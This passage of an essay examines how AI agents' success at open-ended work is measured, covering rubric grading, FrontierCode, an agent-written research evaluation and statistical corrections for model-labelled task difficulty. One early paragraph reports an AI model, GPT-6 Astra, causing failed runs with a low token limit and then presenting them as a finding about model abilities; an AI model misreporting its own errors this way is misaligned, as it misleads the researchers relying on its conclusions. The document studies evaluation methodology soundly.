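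*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Its summary doesn't identify the graders, give a figure for their agreement, or say whether the models saw the criteria. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it, so by that standard the success rate is zero. The 65% therefore isn't comparable with the success rates that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

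One task was to run a pilot experiment, a small trial before a larger study. GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although the low limit had caused them.

A worthless experiment can earn a respectable score on a rubric. Suppose a rubric for this task has ten equally weighted criteria. Six are about execution: testing the right models, using the right questions, repeating each run, saving the data, calculating the averages correctly and plotting them. Four are about judgement: setting a workable token limit, noticing the unanswered runs, tracing them to their cause and drawing a conclusion that the data support. An agent that meets all six execution criteria and notices the unanswered runs, but fails the other three, scores 70%. Splitting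 the six execution criteria into twelve would raise the same experiment's score to 13 out of 16, or 81%. Hong and colleagues similarly warn that their own figure may reflect success on the easier criteria.

A person who judges a result as a whole can catch faults that no single criterion covers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks, set the standard and judged the results alone. The standard was whether Ho would want to use the output. After two rounds of comments, an article by Claude Opus 4.5 was readable but had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. The article might have scored well on a rubric, because each error would have lost it only a few points. But nobody can check an overall verdict point by point, and another researcher might have accepted the article.

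Epoch has since removed one task from the Automation Reports, which was to make a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt. If that task had stayed in with a score of 100%, and all twelve tasks counted equally, the average would be about 68%. Removing it makes sense in a test of what people still have to do. But if Epoch removed every task that models mastered, the average could stay near 65% while models took over more and more of the work.

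*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

### Two research questions, graded by the people who had answered them

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, but ignores harmless changes in the data.

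The papers' authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each one for six days, with $3,000 of API credits, rented processors and access to the web. The criteria came from the NeurIPS review form, and the agents knew that they would be graded on it. One author of each original paper wrote the review:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
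|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well, fixing faults in rented computers and running hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers objected to their reasoning. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, pointed out that the agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after trying only a few. David Africa, the other reviewer, criticised a measure that might be circular. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it.

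Two papers are a very small sample. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that was right, both papers would be rejected 49% of the time. Even at the 76% success rate that Anthropic reports for open-ended tasks, both would be rejected about 6% of the time. Neither paper came close to acceptance, which makes the result more convincing than the two rejections alone. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures.

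Each agent could send its draft to a helper agent that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review template written by people. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the helper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. But it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the two reviewers rejected outright, and it listed the most damaging faults alongside minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues add that the helper may reject everything, which they couldn't test because both papers were poor.

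The human reviewers weren't neutral either. They had spent months on their own answers, knew that an AI had written the papers, and co-authored the evaluation. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A reviewer without their own paper on the question might mind that less. Nguyen's main objection, that a few failed attempts don't prove something is impossible, is harder to attribute to taste because it holds whichever approach a reviewer prefers.

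Some of the evaluation's designers are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence any time soon, so the agents' failure suits their position. They disclose this in the paper and in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of them in AI as Normal Technology. They also recruited collaborators with other views, collected predictions in advance, and reported where the team disagreed. Some co-authors blame the failures on a lack of creativity, while others think the agents got locked into early conclusions.

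For future evaluations, the designers want the core team to include "adversarial collaborators", researchers who disagree with them. This would go further than publishing the reviews and logs, as they did for this evaluation, because critics can use those to challenge the interpretation but can't change which questions the agents got or how long they had.

### Competing meanings of "open-ended"

AI as Normal Technology calls research open-ended when success often isn't immediately clear or verifiable, and when progress depends on testing hypotheses, backtracking and considering unusual approaches. Anthropic's definition is based instead on how loosely the request specifies the problem.

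These definitions can classify the same task differently. Anthropic counts the repair of its crashing training jobs as open-ended because nobody knew the cause at first. By the other definition, the repair is probably a verifiable engineering task, because anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped. The agents did this kind of work well even in the two rejected papers. Claude could therefore succeed at 76% of Anthropic's open-ended tasks and still fail at both research questions.

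Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, use "open-ended" in yet another sense. They list "open-ended optimization of defined metrics" among the things AI can already do, and give the autoresearch project as an example. The agent may try any method, but its performance is measured by a number. Kirgis and colleagues classify the same project as verifiable.

A task with a clear measure of success can still be hard. Owen and Bye describe a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

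Companies could avoid much of this confusion by giving each task two labels, one for how fully the request specifies the method and one for how easily somebody can check the result. Anthropic's rise in open-ended success would be stronger evidence about research if it also held for tasks whose results are hard to check.

### How much of FrontierCode a model grades

More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for the first version of FrontierCode, basing them on their own projects and spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses the same method with 55% more projects and 43% more blocking criteria, which are the requirements a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it.

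The solver gets the project's general guidelines and a short description of the task, but not the criteria. Version 2.0 puts more emphasis on requirements that a careful programmer would work out without being told. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and related code has the same bug, the solver should fix both.

A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. In Anthropic's November comparison, the company's own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. That figure is an average across changes, not the share of Fable's changes that maintainers would merge. The share that clears every blocking criterion must be at least 49.1%, and it would be about 58% if those changes earned 85% of the points on average.

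Maintainers write the criteria, but software applies them, sometimes with the help of a language model:

| What the criterion covers | How the software checks it | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests | Nothing |
| Build, style and existing functions | Runs the project's own commands | Nothing |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail | Nothing |
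| Correct behaviour in complex tasks | Runs tests adapted to the agent's solution | Adapts the tests or the code |
| Scope of the change | Checks which files changed and by how much | Sometimes judges whether the change is in the right place |
| Code quality | Compares a model's score with a threshold | Reads the change and scores it |

Many correctness checks therefore rely only on programs, while a model judges code quality. Lu and colleagues don't say how much of the total score depends on each method, or which model they used as the judge.

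When a model applies a rubric written by people, every solver has to meet the same requirements, such as following the project's conventions, but the model still decides whether a particular change meets them. It can misread the code, become stricter after an upgrade, or favour its own work, as GPT-5 did when it applied human-written medical criteria.

Such mistakes matter more on blocking criteria, because failing one reduces the whole score to zero. Suppose a model judges three of a task's blocking criteria and wrongly fails good work 5% of the time on each. If the mistakes are independent, about 14% of mergeable changes will score zero. A lenient judge gives points to changes that should have scored zero.

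### Good work that a rubric rejects

One FrontierCode task requires a new function for printing every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and the rest directly. Users would see the same text as with the maintainer's solution, but the change failed a blocking criterion and scored zero. The objection is that if somebody later changes where the function sends its output, the first line of each of these warnings will go there without the others. This is a reasonable concern, but another maintainer might have merged the change and tidied it up later.

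To keep rubrics from being too rigid, each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. The author also tries to get a passing score with a wrong solution. These checks cover only the alternatives that somebody thought of. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of wrongly accepted solutions than on SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same post they apply that figure to both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so it is unclear how much the checks reduce wrong rejections.

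The rubrics may also be stricter than maintainers are in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Reviewers often found that the merged change had missed an unusual case, and an automated audit found a security hole in one merged change. Some changes that score zero might therefore have been good enough for the project.

Experts also disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. This is a good reason to look beyond tests, although the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. METR also had to adjust the figure for noise in the maintainers' decisions. NeurIPS, an academic conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues note that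 the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Measuring this disagreement takes at least two people per task, which adds to work that already takes many hours. At 40 hours each, the original 150 FrontierCode tasks took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Kirgis and colleagues needed days of expert time for each review and had one reviewer per paper. Lu and colleagues describe several stages of review for each rubric but don't report how often two maintainers would reach the same verdict on a solution.

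Cognition also has a stake in the results, because it sells Devin and develops its own models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that its model SWE-2 scored 50.0% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, close to the best models, but 23.9% on version 2.0, sixth of the eight models in Cognition's comparison. That drop makes it unlikely that Cognition bent the benchmark in its own favour. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and led it by about six points on both versions, so there is little sign that Cognition had trained SWE-2 narrowly for the older tasks.

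Outsiders can't easily check the rubrics, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the previous version, rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

### A standard for success without a measure of difficulty

A rubric determines which attempts count as successes, but a success rate for hard tasks also requires a way to decide which tasks are hard. The original FrontierCode reports separate scores for its hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. If every task counts equally, it scored roughly 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50.

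Lu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the tasks. If maintainers ranked them before any model tried them, the fall from 87% to 13% shows how quickly the model's performance drops as tasks get harder for people. If Cognition ranked them by the models' scores, part of the fall is circular even if the rubrics are flawless, because the models' failures on a task would have placed it among the hardest 50.

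The size of a change is a poor substitute for a difficulty label. Lu and colleagues found that agents did worse on FrontierCode than on DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, even though FrontierCode's tasks require smaller changes.

Epoch's contrast between clearly defined and open-ended tasks could be circular in a similar way if its researchers sorted the tasks after seeing the results. Fable 5.1 can make a basic chart, but when Epoch gave it many examples of the house style and asked for a graphic, the result was cluttered. Someone who already knew these results could easily decide that only the second task requires judgement.

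Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their questions and classifying them as open-ended before an agent attempted them. A company could do the same with everyday work by having engineers record a difficulty class and a few criteria for success when they delegate a task.

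## Correcting model labels with a human-labelled sample

If engineers label a random sample of the tasks, the company can measure how often the model's labels are wrong and correct the published success rate. It can keep the model's cheap labels for the remaining tasks.

### Getting human labels that don't depend on the outcome

It is best to ask the engineer for a label before the agent starts, when nobody knows how the attempt will go. The agent's interface could pick one session in 400 at random and ask the engineer to choose a difficulty class. At that rate, the 200,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed in 2025 would have given 500 labels. The engineer shouldn't see the model's label, because people tend to agree with a suggestion they see, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Engineers also shouldn't be able to skip the question, or the sample will lack the tasks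 they delegated in a hurry.

Early labels miss any difficulty that only appears during the work, so the company could instead have a second engineer label finished tasks, with the outcome and the solver's name removed. For a repair, this engineer would judge better with a description of the fault, but the fault is usually known only if the repair succeeded, so including a description would reveal the outcome. To prevent this, somebody would have to diagnose the failed tasks too, which is a lot of work.

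The company also has to keep the sample separate from any tasks it uses to improve the labeller's prompt. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even glancing at a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt fits the model to those tasks. The model's measured error on them will then be lower than its error on the remaining tasks.

### The misclassification correction

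Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The usual correction dates from 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. For difficulty labels, sensitivity is the share of truly open-ended tasks that the labeller calls open-ended. Specificity is the share of truly routine tasks that it calls routine. The tasks with an open-ended label are the open-ended ones it recognised plus the routine ones it got wrong:

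observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the labeller is equally likely to call routine and open-ended tasks open-ended, the denominator in the correction is zero and the labels contain no information about which tasks are open-ended.

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the random labeller got 20% of labels wrong, so its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8. Its errors turned a true open-ended success rate of 20% into a reported 32%. Of the 500 solved tasks, 160 were labelled open-ended, or 32%. The corrected share is (0.32 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 20%, or 100 tasks. Of the 500 failed tasks, 340 were labelled open-ended, and the same calculation corrects that share from 68% to 80%, or 400 tasks. The solver therefore completed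 100 of 500 open-ended tasks, which matches the true rate of 20%.

### Separate error rates for solved and failed tasks

The random labeller makes the same share of mistakes on solved and failed tasks, so one pair of error rates is enough. The upgrading labeller marks 20% of the solved routine tasks as open-ended and makes no other mistakes, so its specificity is 0.8 for solved tasks and 1 for failed ones. If the company pools the two groups, it finds that the labeller got 420 of 500 routine tasks right and applies the resulting specificity of 0.84 to both.

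| | Solved open-ended tasks | Failed open-ended tasks | Open-ended success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 180 | 400 | 31.0% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 119 | 381 | 23.8% |
| Corrected separately by outcome | 100 | 400 | 20.0% |

The pooled correction gets the total of 500 open-ended tasks right, so checking the size of the class wouldn't reveal the mistake. Pooling is worse with the downgrading labeller, which marks 30% of solved open-ended tasks as routine, because it raises the solved and failed counts by the same factor and leaves the success rate at the wrong 14.9%. A company that validates its labels without splitting the sample by outcome could therefore publish a "corrected" figure that still contains all of the circular error.

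Correcting with pooled error rates can make a comparison less accurate than the raw verdicts, as a test on real model judges shows. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second. One judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking the first model's answers, and its raw verdicts put that model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The same arithmetic applies to a difficulty report, where error rates may differ between solved and failed tasks.

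Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on one kind of case also apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. It measured the model's errors on 164 pairs that people had labelled, then corrected the results from 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs consisted of two human-written comments, so the paper had to assume that the error rates also apply to such pairs, which it calls plausible but untested. A company that checked its difficulty labels only on successful sessions would be making a similar but less excusable assumption about failed ones.

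In real reports, the success labels can be wrong too. People can check them on the same sample, provided they label each task's difficulty before looking at its outcome. The company can then estimate how many tasks were both open-ended and actually solved.

### How a small sample widens the interval

The company knows the labeller's error rates only approximately, because it measures them on a limited number of tasks. The correction magnifies this uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on just 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

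Splitting the sample by outcome makes each group smaller, so the error rates are less certain. *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios* (Burstyn and Luta, 2025) reanalyses a study of whether night-shift work is linked to breast cancer. Patients may remember their working lives differently from healthy women, so the original researchers had checked both groups' answers against payroll records. Among women who had worked nights, 86% of the patients and 81% of the healthy women said so. The 86% comes from only 58 patients. The original researchers treated the error rates as exact and got a 95% interval of 0.95 to 1.16 for the corrected odds ratio, where 1 means no link. When Burstyn and Luta allowed for uncertainty in the error rates, the interval widened to 0.30 to 1.71.

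Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of a corrected share when a model does the judging:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

Here *p* is the observed share among *n* tasks, θ is the corrected share, *q*₁ is sensitivity and *q*₀ is specificity. The human-labelled sample contains *m*₁ open-ended and *m*₀ routine tasks. The last two terms in the square brackets account for the uncertainty from estimating the error rates. A poor labeller makes the denominator small, which inflates the whole expression.

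Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 tasks, half of them solved, and the company treats the 1,000 as a sample of its continuing work. With the random labeller, the corrected success rate of 20% has a 95% interval from about 8% to 32%, so the company couldn't confidently rule out the uncorrected figure. If it used only the 200 human labels, the interval would be narrower, from about 13% to 27%.

More generally, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the formula implies that a labeller has to be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone. If the true share is 20%, it has to be right 89% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

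Lee and colleagues also say that about 200 human labels can narrow the interval to less than 10 points, but their example is unusually favourable. In it, the judge has a specificity of 0.7 and the observed rate is 30%, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. At an observed rate of 50%, the same judge and sample give an interval about 21 points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

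The misclassification correction uses the human labels only to measure error rates. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for scientific data in general, also uses them as direct evidence about the quantity of interest. If an open-ended label counts as 1 and a routine label as 0, then

estimated share = average model label on the other tasks − average of (model label − human label) in the sample.

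With the upgrading labeller, the model labels 36% of solved tasks open-ended. In the human-labelled sample, the model also labels 36% of solved tasks open-ended, but people label 20%. Subtracting the 16-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 36% − 16% = 20%. For failed tasks, the model and people both label 80% open-ended. This method doesn't require estimating sensitivity or specificity, or assuming anything about why the model errs.

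A later version adds a weight, λ, which controls how much the model's labels count:

estimated share = human average in the sample + λ × (model average on the other tasks − model average in the sample).

At λ = 0 the company uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the model is biased, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. But the company has to estimate the best λ from the same small sample, so this guarantee is weaker when there are few labels.

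How much the model's labels add depends on ρ, their correlation with the human ones. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a model:

effective labels = *n* ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*)),

where *n* is the number of human labels and *N* the total number of tasks. For the random labeller ρ² is about 0.26, so 200 human labels are worth about 254. That narrows the interval to between 14% and 26%. Having the model label a million tasks instead of 1,000 would raise the effective number only to about 272, because more labels from a mediocre labeller can't replace accurate ones. A labeller that is right 95% of the time has a ρ² of about 0.73, and the 200 labels would then be worth about 480.

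For an interval of five points either side of 20%, the company would need roughly 400 human labels without a model, 325 with the random labeller and 150 with the labeller that is right 95% of the time. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and publishes no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. These minimums are for the method to work properly and don't guarantee a useful answer. With 30 solved and 30 failed tasks in the sample, the example's interval would still extend about ten points either side. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning the sample size in advance.

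Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on Chatbot Arena data in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They used human verdicts for a tenth of each dataset, or 41 to 49 comparisons, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the misclassification correction and 27 to 30 points wide with tuned prediction-powered inference. About 45 human verdicts alone would give an interval of roughly 25 points, so the model judges seem to have added no precision. Their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, while random guessing would give 1.

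The method can also fail when the model's labels are very poor. In Fiedler's biology test, prediction-powered inference correctly put the first model ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell outside the interval.

The older misclassification correction has one advantage if a company reuses its human labels. Suppose 20% of solved tasks are open-ended in spring and 40% in autumn. The random labeller's observed share rises from 32% to 44%. Subtracting the spring error of 12 points from the autumn share gives 32%, while the misclassification correction gives the correct 40%. That correction works only if sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, and they may well change when a new agent produces different-looking sessions. A fresh sample for each report is safer with either method.

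The sample can include a larger share of some kinds of task than others. If only 100 of the 1,000 tasks are open-ended, a random sample of 200 will include about 20 of them, perhaps four of which the model solved. The company can sample more of the tasks that the model calls open-ended, then weight each task to correct for the imbalance. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) simulated medical studies in *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction*. They found that sampling by group increased efficiency by an average of 31% when the validation sample was a tenth of the study, and 10% when it was two fifths.

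### High agreement doesn't replace a correction

A company's uncorrected figures can mislead even when its labeller agrees well with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between two equally good systems to see how often biased judges would produce a statistically significant difference. For scores on a scale, the risk of such a false finding was highest when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a strongly biased judge with an agreement of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

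A likely reason is that a consistent judge has little random noise to mask its bias. Overall agreement also can't show whether a judge's mistakes are mainly on solved tasks, as the upgrading labeller's are.

### Preventing errors before correcting them

A correction works better when there is less to correct, and several choices in the design of a report reduce particular errors:

| Design choice | What it removes | What it leaves |
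|---|---|---|
| Label difficulty before the attempt | Any influence of the outcome | Mistakes about tasks whose difficulty only appears later |
| Hide the outcome and the solver's name | Direct influence of the result, and bias towards a named model | Clues in the length and style of the session |
| Keep one labeller across reports | False trends from a change of labeller | A constant bias, and new errors as sessions change |
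| Relabel old tasks with the new labeller | Breaks in the trend when the labeller changes | Errors that both labellers make |
| Use labellers from several developers | Some of the quirks and family preference of a single developer's models | Errors that most models share |

Keeping the same labeller is difficult with a commercial model, because its developer may update or retire it. The company can avoid this by storing a copy of an open-weight model. The prompt also has to stay fixed. *Who Drifted* (2026), which is about telling a change in a system from a change in its judge, created a harsher judge by telling the same model to pick the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt.

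A new labeller is not necessarily stricter or better than the one it replaces. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges from two developers. Only one change, from a very small Qwen model to a somewhat larger one, brought a reliable improvement.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different justification for each. Using it instead of the old version to select the best 30% would have changed more than half of the selection.

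According to Zhang and Yang, the company can convert the old scores to the new scale if all scores have moved by a similar amount, but has to rescore the old items if their order has changed. It shouldn't use the new judge if that judge gives nearly everything the same score. Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems with about 200 trial judgements. The trial judgements have to cover the same kind of work as the report, because the Mistral model that failed on research proposals could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones. They set the check's exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the thresholds then gave suitable diagnoses for two more pairs of models.

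For difficulty labels, the company can run the new labeller on the old human-labelled sample to measure its error rates on those tasks without new human work. The company still needs human labels for recent tasks, because the old sample can't show how the new labeller handles sessions by newer agents.

### Errors that no labeller or correction removes

Labellers from several developers are less independent than they seem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth

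*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

People also disagreed about some of these items, so a model that disagreed with the majority wasn't always unreasonable. But models share mistakes about difficulty, as Li and colleagues found with exam questions, so a panel of models can't replace a human-labelled sample.

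Human labels also contain errors, which the corrections don't account for. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines sensitivity for samples whose disease status is known "with certainty", but engineers are rarely certain about a task's difficulty. Suppose they mislabel 10% of tasks at random. They will call 26% of the solved tasks open-ended and 74% of the failed ones, so even a perfect correction of the model's labels will give a success rate of 26% on open-ended tasks instead of 20%. Having two engineers label some of the same tasks would show how often they disagree, as experts do when they judge the quality of finished work, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes that both make.

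People's standards can also drift. An engineer who has watched agents fix obscure faults for a year may start to call such faults routine, and the open-ended class will then contain only harder work. This would hide progress, just as a model labeller can when it judges difficulty by its own abilities. The company can test for drift by mixing some of last year's requests, unmarked, into this year's human sample. Engineers may recognise a few, so the old requests should come from other teams.
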